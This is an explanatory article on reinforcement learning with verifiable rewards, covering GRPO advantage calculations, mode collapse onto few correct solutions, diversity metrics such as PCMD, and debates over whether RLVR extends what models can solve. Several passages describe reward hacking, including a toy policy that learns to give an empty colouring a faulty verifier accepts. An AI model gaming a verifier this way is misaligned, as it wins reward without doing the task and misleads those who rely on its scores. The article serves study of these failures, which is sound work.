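# Mode collapse and reward hacking in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and supervised losses as a countermeasure

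## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a computer program, the verifier, checks each answer the model produces and returns a reward. Developers use it where a program can determine whether an answer is right, such as mathematics problems with a known result, code that must pass tests, formal proofs, and games with a winner. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train an open language model. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a second neural network, the reward model, which developers train on people's preferences. *Tulu 3* kept that method's objective but replaced the reward model with a verifier.

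RLVR is appealing partly because a fixed rule should be harder to fool than a neural network. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used only rules to reward its reasoning tasks, partly because it found neural reward models prone to reward hacking in large runs. Reward hacking means gaining the reward without doing what the task was meant to require, and it can still happen with rules, since a verifier can also accept a bad answer. A second known side effect of RLVR is mode collapse, in which the model's correct answers concentrate on fewer and fewer distinct solutions during training. This may happen when a verifier only marks answers right or wrong, and so gives every correct answer the same reward. One proposed countermeasure adds a supervised loss, which trains the model to imitate example answers, to the reinforcement learning (RL) objective.

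### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers y, written π(y | x), which RL researchers call the policy. The probabilities of all answers sum to one, so when training makes one answer more likely, it makes others less likely.

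In each training step, the model answers each prompt several times. Sampling is random, so the answers differ. Each complete answer is called a rollout. DeepSeek-AI trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts per step. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The verifier then scores each rollout. For math problems, DeepSeek-AI told the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and compared that answer with the known result. For programming problems, DeepSeek-AI ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The usual reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Verifiers can accept incorrect answers (false positives) and reject correct ones (false negatives). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards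 under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes verifiers by the rates of these two errors.

Next comes the comparison between rollouts. The most common RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice trained a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of the group of rollouts for the same prompt instead, and a rollout's advantage is its distance above or below that average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

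GRPO advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), that leaves out the division:

Dr. GRPO advantage = reward − group mean

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and two answers are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Under Dr. GRPO, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each incorrect one −0.25. GRPO also divides these by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, which gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. In both cases the eight advantages sum to zero.

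The last part of the step is the update. For every rollout there is a direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the log-probability of that rollout rises fastest, written ∇ log π(yᵢ | x). The optimiser adds these directions up, each weighted by its advantage Aᵢ, over the G rollouts of the group:

update = (1/G) × Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

A positive advantage raises the probability of a rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. The correctness of the answer affects the advantage only through the reward, so if the verifier had wrongly accepted one of the two "correct" rollouts above, that rollout would get the same +1.73 as the sound one.

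GRPO also clips the update. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the later batches the policy differed from the one that had produced them. The algorithm divides each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and stops rewarding further change once this ratio leaves a set range.

When all eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 1 and every reward equals it; when all eight are wrong, the mean is 0 and the same holds. All the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. GRPO's division does not rescue such a group, even though its standard deviation is also zero: implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, and zero divided by a small number is still zero. If p is the chance that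 a single rollout is correct, a group of G rollouts is silent in this way with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight rollouts, the chance that a group is silent, meaning every rollout gets the same reward, is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time and 43% for one it solves a tenth of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and calculated that, on average, 44% of groups of eight would be silent. Much of the computation in RLVR therefore goes into rollouts that have no effect on the model. The DAPO algorithm discards silent groups and samples others.

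Bay and Yearick also show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update for a prompt is the average direction of the correct rollouts minus the average direction of the incorrect ones, multiplied by the standard deviation σ under GRPO and by σ² under Dr. GRPO. One correct answer among eight has a GRPO advantage of +2.65, against +1 for each correct answer in an evenly split group, but the lopsided group as a whole has a smaller multiplier, 0.33 against 0.50. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as giving the most weight to prompts that are almost decided, which is true of single rollouts but not of whole groups. GRPO's division by σ narrows the gap between the groups. If the difference between the correct and incorrect averages is equally large in both, the lopsided group counts for 66% as much as the even one under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

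Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division of each rollout's loss by its number of tokens. This division makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one, and Liu and colleagues trace part of the growth in answer length during training to this effect.

### The supervised loss and the KL penalty

Everything in the step above depends on what the model happens to sample. A supervised loss does not. Developers take an example answer y of |y| tokens and train the model to assign it a high probability:

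supervised loss = −(1/|y|) × Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token that the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69. In RL training, this loss is meant to keep chosen answers probable even if the model no longer produces them on its own.

*DeepSeekMath* writes the supervised and GRPO losses as the same gradient with different coefficients. In supervised training the coefficient is 1 for every example, and in GRPO it is the advantage, with a correction from the KL penalty (described below). RL reweights the model's own rollouts according to reward and can make an answer less likely. As Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, supervised training instead raises the probability of a fixed set of examples uniformly. A supervised loss can therefore still change the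 model on a prompt where all eight rollouts failed.

To use both, developers add them:

total loss = RL loss + α × supervised loss

Here, minimising the RL loss produces the GRPO or Dr. GRPO update, and α sets the balance between the RL and supervised losses. Minimising their sum trains the model on both the reward and the examples in the same run. For example, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, set α to 0.10 and drew the examples from the model's own earlier successes. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), lists a small share of supervised updates as an optional part of the RLVR recipe, used to stabilise training.

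An older way to hold a model in place is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With π₀ for a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL, the divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers y drawn from π

and developers add β × KL(π‖π₀) to the loss. The penalty is there to stop the policy from drifting far from the reference model while it collects reward. It names no particular answers to keep; it charges for departures in general. Suppose the policy ends up always giving one answer that the reference model gave 2% of the time. The divergence is then log 50, about 3.9. With β = 0.001, the weight in *DeepSeek-R1*, this costs 0.004, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

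That weight is very small, and DeepSeek-AI loosened the constraint further by replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. *DeepSeekMath* had used a weight of 0.04. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty altogether. They argue that it exists because a reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and that a rule-based verifier doesn't have this limitation. The argument holds as long as the rule is correct for every answer. If the rule wrongly accepts some answers, there is again a reason to keep the policy away from them.

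### Counting correct answers and counting solutions

Judging whether a model has lost variety requires a rule for when two correct answers count as different. For example, a model might be asked to colour a graph of three vertices, each joined to the other two, using the colours 1, 2 and 3 so that no two joined vertices share a colour. There are six valid colourings: 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. The answers "1, 2, 3" and "123" differ as text but give the same colouring. Each colouring is a solution mode, a class of correct answers that count as one solution however they are worded.

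d'Aliberti and colleagues, whose own opening example is a colouring problem with six solutions, built a benchmark called ModeBench in which the verifier reports the mode along with the verdict. What counts as a mode depends on the task. In their arithmetic puzzles, where the model must make 18 out of 3, 6 and 9, the expressions (3 + 6) + 9 and 9 + (6 + 3) are one mode because only the order of the terms differs, and 9 × 6 / 3 is another. These are choices, and a coarser choice would give lower diversity. The benefit is that a program makes the decision cheaply and in the same way every time.

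The standard measure of success over several attempts ignores modes. If P is the probability that one sampled answer is correct, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

With P = 0.1 and k = 8 this gives 0.57, so a group of eight rollouts has a 0.43 chance of containing no correct answer. Liu and colleagues use pass@8 to judge whether a model is ready for RL because a model that never samples a correct answer never receives a reward to learn from.

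For variety, d'Aliberti and colleagues define pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD). Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of the different modes among the model's correct answers. Then

PCMD = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

which is the probability that two correct answers, drawn independently, belong to different modes. If 75% of correct answers fall in one mode and 25% in another, PCMD is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.375. It is 0 when all correct answers are the same and 0.83 when they spread evenly over six colourings. The same information reads more easily as an effective number of modes, 1 / (1 − PCMD), which equals 6 for the even spread and 1.6 for the 75/25 split.

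*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) computes the effective number differently, as the exponential of the entropy of the mode shares, which gives 1.75 for the 75/25 split. Its modes are solution strategies as judged by a model, so figures from the two papers are not interchangeable.

Estimating PCMD requires at least two correct answers to the same prompt, and PCMD is undefined when there are none. As training makes a model more accurate, more prompts qualify, so a before-and-after comparison may average over slightly different sets of prompts. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge this and require at least 20 qualifying prompts both before and after training.

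Since pass@k depends only on P and PCMD only on the shares, one can rise while the other falls. For example, a policy that gives each of the six colourings 2% of the time and is wrong otherwise has a pass@8 of 0.64 and a PCMD of 0.83. If training changes it to give one colouring 55% of the time and the other five 1% each, pass@8 rises to 0.999 and PCMD falls to 0.16. Counting the different correct answers in a sample would not reveal this loss of diversity, because the model is right much more often after training and the expected number of distinct colourings in eight attempts rises from 0.90 to 1.38.

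### Learning, mode collapse and reward hacking

Training moves probability between answers, and three kinds of movement are easy to confuse. In learning, probability moves from wrong answers to right ones. In mode collapse, it moves from several right answers to one of them. In reward hacking, it moves from honest attempts at the task to answers that the verifier falsely accepts. Yu and colleagues explicitly distinguish learning from mode collapse, saying that a policy that becomes more certain because it makes fewer errors has not collapsed. They also insist that a reward of 1 shows only that the verifier accepted the answer.

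The colouring problem can illustrate all three. Suppose the verifier checks the colours along each edge but skips uncoloured vertices, so it accepts an empty colouring. The policy initially gives this empty answer 1% of the time. The table shows this invented policy after different changes; pass@8 and PCMD count only genuine colourings.

| | Most common colouring | Each of the other five | Empty answer | Rejected answers | Mean reward | pass@8 | PCMD |
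|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% | 1% | 87% | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Learning | 10% | 10% | 1% | 39% | 0.61 | 0.999 | 0.83 |
| Mode collapse | 11% | 0.2% | 1% | 87% | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Learning with mode collapse | 55% | 1% | 1% | 39% | 0.61 | 0.999 | 0.16 |
| Reward hacking | 1% | 1% | 55% | 39% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Developers watch the reward during a run, but three of the rows have the same mean reward, 0.61. Mode collapse alone does not change the reward. Distinguishing learning from learning with mode collapse requires knowing the share of each mode, and detecting reward hacking requires a check on correctness other than the verifier that supplied the reward.

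Without that second check, reward hacking can look like mode collapse. If the faulty verifier is also used to compute the metrics, and counts the empty answer as a seventh solution, the policy in the last row has a pass@8 of 0.999 and a PCMD of 0.19. These values are almost the same as those for the policy that learned to colour the graph but produces mostly one colouring.

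## Why training concentrates on a few correct solutions, and how much is lost

Training favours one correct solution over others because the update acts on each answer in proportion to how often the model already produces it. The reward doesn't explain this preference, since a right-or-wrong verifier rewards every correct answer equally.

### A policy with two correct solutions

Suppose a policy chooses among three outcomes: correct solution A with probability 0.30, correct solution B with probability 0.10, and failure with probability 0.60. Each outcome has an adjustable number z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

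π(outcome) = e^z(outcome) / (sum of e^z over all outcomes)

The expected reward is the chance of a correct answer, P = 0.40. Policy-gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, moves each logit in proportion to its effect on P. For a correct solution this effect is the solution's probability times the failure rate:

change in z(A) = π(A) × (1 − P) = 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

change in z(B) = π(B) × (1 − P) = 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

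Rollouts of A and B each have an advantage of 0.60, but A is sampled three times as often, so its logit increases three times as much as B's. The logit for failure falls by 0.24.

After one step of size 1, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of e^(0.18 − 0.06), from 3.0 to 3.38. Both solutions become more likely, A at 38% and B at 11%, because both gain probability from failure, but B's share of the correct answers falls from 25% to 23%. A starts the next step further ahead, which widens the gap between the two pushes relative to the failure rate, and this feedback loop leads to mode collapse.

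The weight w is e^z, scaled so that the weights at the start equal the probabilities. If the steps are very small, 1/w(B) − 1/w(A) stays constant throughout training, here at 1/0.10 − 1/0.30 = 6.67. B's weight can therefore never exceed 1/6.67 = 0.15, while A's grows without limit. The table shows this policy as its accuracy rises.

| Accuracy | A | B | Ratio of A to B | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
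| 40% | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 4.6 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 24 | 0.08 |

B's probability rises at first, peaks at about 12.5%, and then falls, even though the verifier accepts B every time. Training also slows down, because each update is multiplied by the failure rate. The policy needs about nine steps of the size above to reach 90% accuracy and about fifty more to reach 99%. If the policy stopped failing, all advantages would be zero and the split between A and B would stop changing.

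Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. With pᵢ for the probability of outcome i and aᵢ for its advantage, the ratio between any two outcomes changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

For A and B this is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. The paper concludes that the objective of maximising expected reward itself causes collapse, and its abstract calls collapse inevitable regardless of exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm. But the proof only covers gradient ascent on softmax logits, and a different optimiser gives a different result.

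The natural gradient is one such optimiser. It measures step size by the change in probabilities, whereas the ordinary gradient measures it by the change in logits. For a policy with one logit per outcome, this cancels the probability that multiplies the advantage. Yu and colleagues give the ordinary update as probability times advantage and the natural update as advantage alone. Under the natural gradient, the logits of A and B both rise by 0.60 and the logit of failure falls by 0.40. After a unit step, the policy gives A 48% of the time and B 16%, so accuracy has risen from 40% to 64% and the expected ratio is still 3.0. The reward is the same under both gradients, so the concentration must come from the optimisation.

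d'Aliberti and colleagues reach the same view of the reward: once every answer is correct, any division among the correct modes earns the same. They also show that Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, a variant that divides the advantage by the group's mean reward, push a policy like this one in the same average direction at different speeds. The same holds for GRPO, with its division by the standard deviation.

In a real language model, solutions share tokens and parameters instead of each having its own logit, and practical optimisers clip and rescale the gradient. The toy model therefore predicts the direction of the change but not its size, which has to be measured in experiments. Sinha and colleagues trained a small policy on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO put most of the policy's probability on one region, even though the training included an entropy bonus, which rewards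 randomness. Their remedy, which divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, is discussed later with the other countermeasures.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training language models, GRPO and evolution strategies, using the same kind of reward and about the same amount of computation. Evolution strategies make many randomly perturbed copies of a model, score each with the verifier, and move the parameters towards the copies that did well. After training on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems, the GRPO models scored below the originals on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32, but their gain in pass@1 was smaller than GRPO's. This fits the idea that the same reward narrows a model more under one optimiser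 than under another, though the models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and the result may not carry over to larger ones.

### Rare solutions drop out of the sample

The calculation above used the average update, as if the model sampled infinitely many rollouts, but real groups are small. A solution mode with probability 0.02 is absent from 72% of groups of 16, since 0.98¹⁶ = 0.72. A mode with probability 0.002 is absent from 97%.

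A solution absent from the sampled group gets no direct update, but its probability can still fall. In the toy policy at 90% accuracy, A has a probability of 80%, B 10% and failure 10%. If a group of eight contains seven A's, one failure and no B, the mean reward is 0.875, so each A has an advantage of 0.125 and the failure has an advantage of −0.875. A unit step of Dr. GRPO leaves B's logit unchanged, but B's probability drops from 10% to 9.2% because A's share of the total grows.

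Earlier in training, the same accident doesn't lower B's probability. With the original probabilities, a group of three A's and five failures raises B slightly, to 10.5%, because the failures lose more probability than A gains. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, all modes missing from a group lose probability, including correct ones, when every correct mode in the group is more probable than every incorrect one. This condition is typical of prompts the model already answers well.

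Fan and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited samples, no correct mode ever loses probability. Their theorem describes the endpoint of training with a KL penalty, where the policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each correct answer by the same factor, so A and B would keep their 3-to-1 ratio. The table above instead follows plain gradient ascent without a penalty, so B can decline even under the average update. Neither the objective, which Sinha and colleagues blame, nor small samples, which Fan and colleagues blame, is the whole cause of the concentration. The objective doesn't determine how probability is split between correct solutions, the gradient favours the more common solution on average, and small groups make a rare one hard to recover.

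A mode becomes harder to recover as it gets rarer. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the update to a mode's logit is at most a constant times π(1 − π), where π is the mode's probability, so the update approaches zero as π does. In a pure on-policy method, where the model learns only from its current samples, a lost solution has to reappear by chance before training can reinforce it.

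The loss can also spread between prompts, because all of them share the model's parameters. Fan and colleagues call this semantic coupling. In a small experiment with cat breeds, they trained only on the class Persian, and accuracy on the held-out class Siamese fell. It fell faster when the two classes were more closely coupled. In RLVR, a solution may therefore become rarer even on a problem that hasn't appeared in training.

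### How much diversity ModeBench finds

ModeBench, the benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, measures this loss with PCMD. It has five kinds of problem:

- colouring a graph
- Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target
- writing a Python function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers
- choosing a sequence of algebraic moves that isolates x
- choosing ingredients that satisfy nutritional and dietary limits

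The number of known solutions per problem averages about six for graphs, between four and five for Countdown, five for algebra, 18 for ingredients and 229 for Python. Each task has 384 training problems and 128 separate test problems.

The main before-and-after comparison used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. On each of the five tasks, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained it separately with Dr. GRPO, GRPO and MaxRL. Each run made eight passes over the problems with 16 rollouts per prompt, and was repeated with five random seeds. PCMD was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task.

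The most striking change was in Python, where the untrained model solved 73 of the 128 test prompts in more than one way, but as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO. Unlike PCMD, this count also depends on accuracy.

A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, kept hardly more than one effective solution per problem after Dr. GRPO, with an average PCMD of 0.004 over the five tasks. Using 50% more rollouts did not help much. PCMD was 0.013 when the extra rollouts were used for longer training, and 0.008 when they were used to increase the group size from 16 to 24. Much larger groups might help more, since going from 16 to 24 only reduces the chance of missing a solution that the model samples 2% of the time from 72% to 62%.

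d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and open frontier models. On the first three difficulty levels these models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, with a mean PCMD of 0.232, or about 1.3 effective solutions. The most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1,024 answers to 128 hard graph problems, eight per problem, and all of them were valid. The eight answers contained 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts at each Python problem turned up between one and four solutions, less than 2% of those available.

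These figures show that high accuracy and low diversity go together in current models, but they do not show that RLVR is the reason. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the frontier models only after several kinds of training, with no earlier versions for comparison. A model may also repeat one answer because the prompt asks for just one. Sampling settings also affect diversity. With reasoning off, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's temperature (the amount of randomness in sampling) from 0 to 2 increased the number of different solutions in eight attempts from 0.67 to 1.15, while single-answer accuracy fell from 62% to 56%.

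The training experiments are also limited because their prompts asked for only a final answer, without written reasoning, so that a program could identify the mode. Most uses of RLVR involve long reasoning, where one strategy can take many forms. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this gap by training Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters on mathematics problems with full solutions, under six RLVR objectives. Every trained model for which they could report a figure used a narrower range of correct strategies than before training. They trained each model once, for a single pass over 8,000 problems, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

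Developers often monitor token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, to detect collapse. Yu and colleagues found it unreliable. Training with one objective, GTPO, brought entropy close to zero early on, but the two models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of the problems on the MATH500 test. Entropy can also fall because a model settles on one wording for a solution.

### Where in the answer the loss occurs

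A model may stop producing a solution because it has lost the ability to carry it out, or because it no longer starts it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) distinguished these possibilities using Countdown puzzles, where a program can list every valid solution. They measured coverage, the share of a puzzle's solutions that a model finds in 320 attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO, and also examined a public series of checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) from a GRPO run.

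| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Zhou and Li report that coverage falls by up to 67%, with the largest drop in the PPO run, from 0.337 at step 50 to 0.111 at the end of training. The untrained model's coverage was only 0.097, mostly because fewer than 3% of its answers followed the required format. Training therefore raised coverage and then reversed most of the gain, leaving the final model with slightly more coverage than the original. Zhou and Li write that pass@1 grew more than fiftyfold after step 50, but their table shows a rise from 0.051 to 0.285, which is less than sixfold. Under GRPO, coverage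 fell by 43% while pass@1 rose to three and a half times its earlier value.

Coverage normally rises with accuracy. Here it fell while accuracy rose, so the correct answers must have become much more concentrated. Mean coverage also dropped from 0.564 to 0.286 on 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275, so the effect isn't limited to puzzles the model can no longer solve.

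To locate the loss, Zhou and Li took valid solutions from their solver and measured how probable each token was early and late in training. Under PPO, tokens up to the first arithmetic operation lost an average of 4.50 nats of log-probability each, making them about 90 times less likely. Later tokens lost 0.28 nats, a factor of about 1.3. Under GRPO, the losses were 8.08 and 0.71 nats. The model had mostly stopped choosing certain first moves, while the probability of the arithmetic that follows them had changed little.

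They then supplied the first move. For example, they began the model's answer with "Let me try: 4 *" when the numbers were 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target was 24. At PPO step 275, the model completed a valid solution of the chosen type 21.2% of the time with this help and 1.8% without it. Some of this gap is expected, because a correct first move makes any puzzle easier. But the success rate with the same kind of opening also rose from 11.3% at step 50 to 21.2% at step 275, so the model had become better at finishing solutions that it rarely began.

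The clearest cases were 28 types of opening that appeared at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the later model completed 52.9% of them, against 47.5% for the earlier one. The later model could still complete these solutions but no longer started them on its own. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining a model's internals, finding that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing the output distribution and leaves the internal representations of errors largely unchanged.

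The feedback loop may explain this pattern. A choice at the start of an answer commits the model to a family of solutions, and A and B in the toy policy can stand for two such choices. In Countdown, only 6 to 10 tokens follow the first move, so few decisions remain to separate one solution from another. In ordinary mathematics problems, hundreds of tokens follow, and Zhou and Li find that mistakes along the way become a second obstacle.

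A GSM8K word problem shows the same loss. Henry planned to bake twice as many cookies as last year, baked 15 more than planned, dropped 5, and ended up with 110. A solver can find last year's number by working backwards from 110 or by setting up an equation. The original seven-billion-parameter Qwen model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RLVR, it never did so in 64 attempts, 53 of which used the same equation. Every answer could still be obtained by supplying one opening sentence, but asking for variety may not be enough. On Countdown, a prompt that requested a different method raised coverage by only 0.014.

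RLVR can, however, improve accuracy without a large loss of variety. It did so in OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters that had already gone through supervised training and then training on preferences. Across six mathematics tests, RLVR raised pass@1 from 0.508 to 0.613 and pass@64 from 0.784 to 0.828, and the variety of first calculations fell only slightly. OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen models in its data and its whole training history, so comparing them can't establish why it kept more of its variety.

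### Whether RLVR narrows or extends what a model can solve

The losses described so far are of different solutions to the same problem. Researchers also disagree about how many problems a model can solve at all. They usually measure this with pass@k at a large k, which treats a problem as within the model's reach if at least one of several hundred attempts succeeds.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the RLVR models solved more, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it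 could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) argued for the same view.

Lucky guesses over many attempts do not explain the base model's success on the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to these problems. The base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model had one for 23 of 25.

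The main evidence on the other side came from ProRL, a recipe for much longer RL training, whose developers reported that it expands the set of problems a model can solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) tested ProRL's second version and 19 other released RL models, all trained from models that already wrote long reasoning. It divided each model's gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing more answers before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and reach. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight finished attempts, minus the loss on problems that the RL model got wrong in all eight. The subtraction makes luck count equally for both models.

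On the four physics and mathematics test sets, reach added at most 2.1 percentage points. Most models gained in reliability. At the token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's entire gain on physics came from finishing answers within the limit, and giving the starting model more tokens generally closes most of such a gap. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and only 3.5% held up after further sampling or a reading of the solutions. These results are strong evidence against large gains in reach among these models. But eight attempts are too few to settle the claims about pass@256 or pass@1024, and all the starting models had learned from other models' reasoning, which may have left less for RL to add.

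*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that average pass@k may fall even if a model learns to solve some new problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its success rate is roughly 1/8, and its pass@256 on that problem is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is 1 to fourteen decimal places. Further training on the problem cannot raise pass@256 but can still make the model narrower. Most updates go to problems of this kind, so the loss from narrowing may outweigh the gain from newly solved problems.

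In their own runs on a Qwen mathematics model with seven billion parameters, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. Over the last three quarters of training, from the 5th to the 20th pass over the data, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

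Chen and colleagues then restricted the updates to problems where all eight rollouts failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO learns nothing from such problems, because it subtracts the group's average reward and all eight rewards are equal. But their verifier gives −1 for a wrong answer, and an update that used this reward without subtracting the average would make all eight failed responses less likely and leave more probability for other responses. The experiment is better evidence that RL can raise pass@256 above the base model's than that ordinary RLVR does so.

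Part of the disagreement is about what "unsolvable" means. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts about 8% of the time, so some problems that seem to become solvable after training were already solvable before it. A softmax policy never assigns a solution zero probability, and no finite number of failures could prove that a model does. Researchers can measure whether training makes a solution common enough to use when it was previously too rare to find.

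The measured effect of RLVR also depends on which checkpoints are compared. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that during early RL training of a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. In Zhou and Li's PPO run, pass@256 rose from 0.228 to 0.596 and then fell to 0.385, so RLVR appears to extend what the model can solve if step 50 is compared with the untrained model, but to narrow it if step 275 is compared with step 50. Much of the early rise in the Countdown case probably came from the model learning the answer format rather than a new way of reasoning.

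For the typical released model, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and clear cases of new solutions are rare. But the evidence doesn't support a fixed ceiling, because early training can widen what a model finds in practice, and the later decline depends on how long developers train and on which problems.

### When narrowing is harmless and when it hurts

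Pass@k on a single problem depends only on the model's total accuracy on that problem, so mode collapse doesn't by itself lower it. For example, a user who wants one colouring of a graph loses nothing if the model always gives the same valid one.

The loss matters when another problem requires the neglected solution. Suppose a model chooses between methods A and B with the same probabilities on two problems. Both methods work on the first problem, but only B works on the second. If training on only the first problem reduces the model's use of B from 25% to 4% on both, pass@8 on the second falls from 0.90 to 0.28.

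*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) ties the effect of narrowing to the base model's most common answer on a prompt. If that answer is correct, narrowing helps, and repeated sampling had little to add. If the correct answer appears but is in the minority, narrowing can remove it. For example, a model that gives the right answer 5% of the time succeeds in 96% of cases when it has 64 attempts and a verifier to choose among them. If the rate drops to 0.1%, it succeeds in 6%. Pass@1 falls by only 4.9 percentage points, which gains on easier problems can easily hide.

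RLVR protects that 5% only when the model samples a correct answer. A group of eight contains no correct answer 66% of the time, and GRPO then makes no update for that prompt. Meanwhile, updates from other prompts continue and may favour a different approach. Problems at the edge of a model's ability therefore get the least protection, and they are also the ones on which repeated sampling, search and reranking are most useful.

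Narrowing can be a problem even when every answer is correct. A user may want to choose among several valid plans for reasons the verifier doesn't check, such as taste or price. A constraint may also change and rule out the model's usual answer. Yu and colleagues reserve the term "harmful collapse" for a loss of solution modes that comes with lower pass@k at large k or worse performance on unfamiliar problems. They found that models that kept more modes also tended to have better results at large k, but they describe this link as exploratory. PCMD alone does not show whether a lost solution was worth keeping.

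## How errors in the verifier become learned shortcuts

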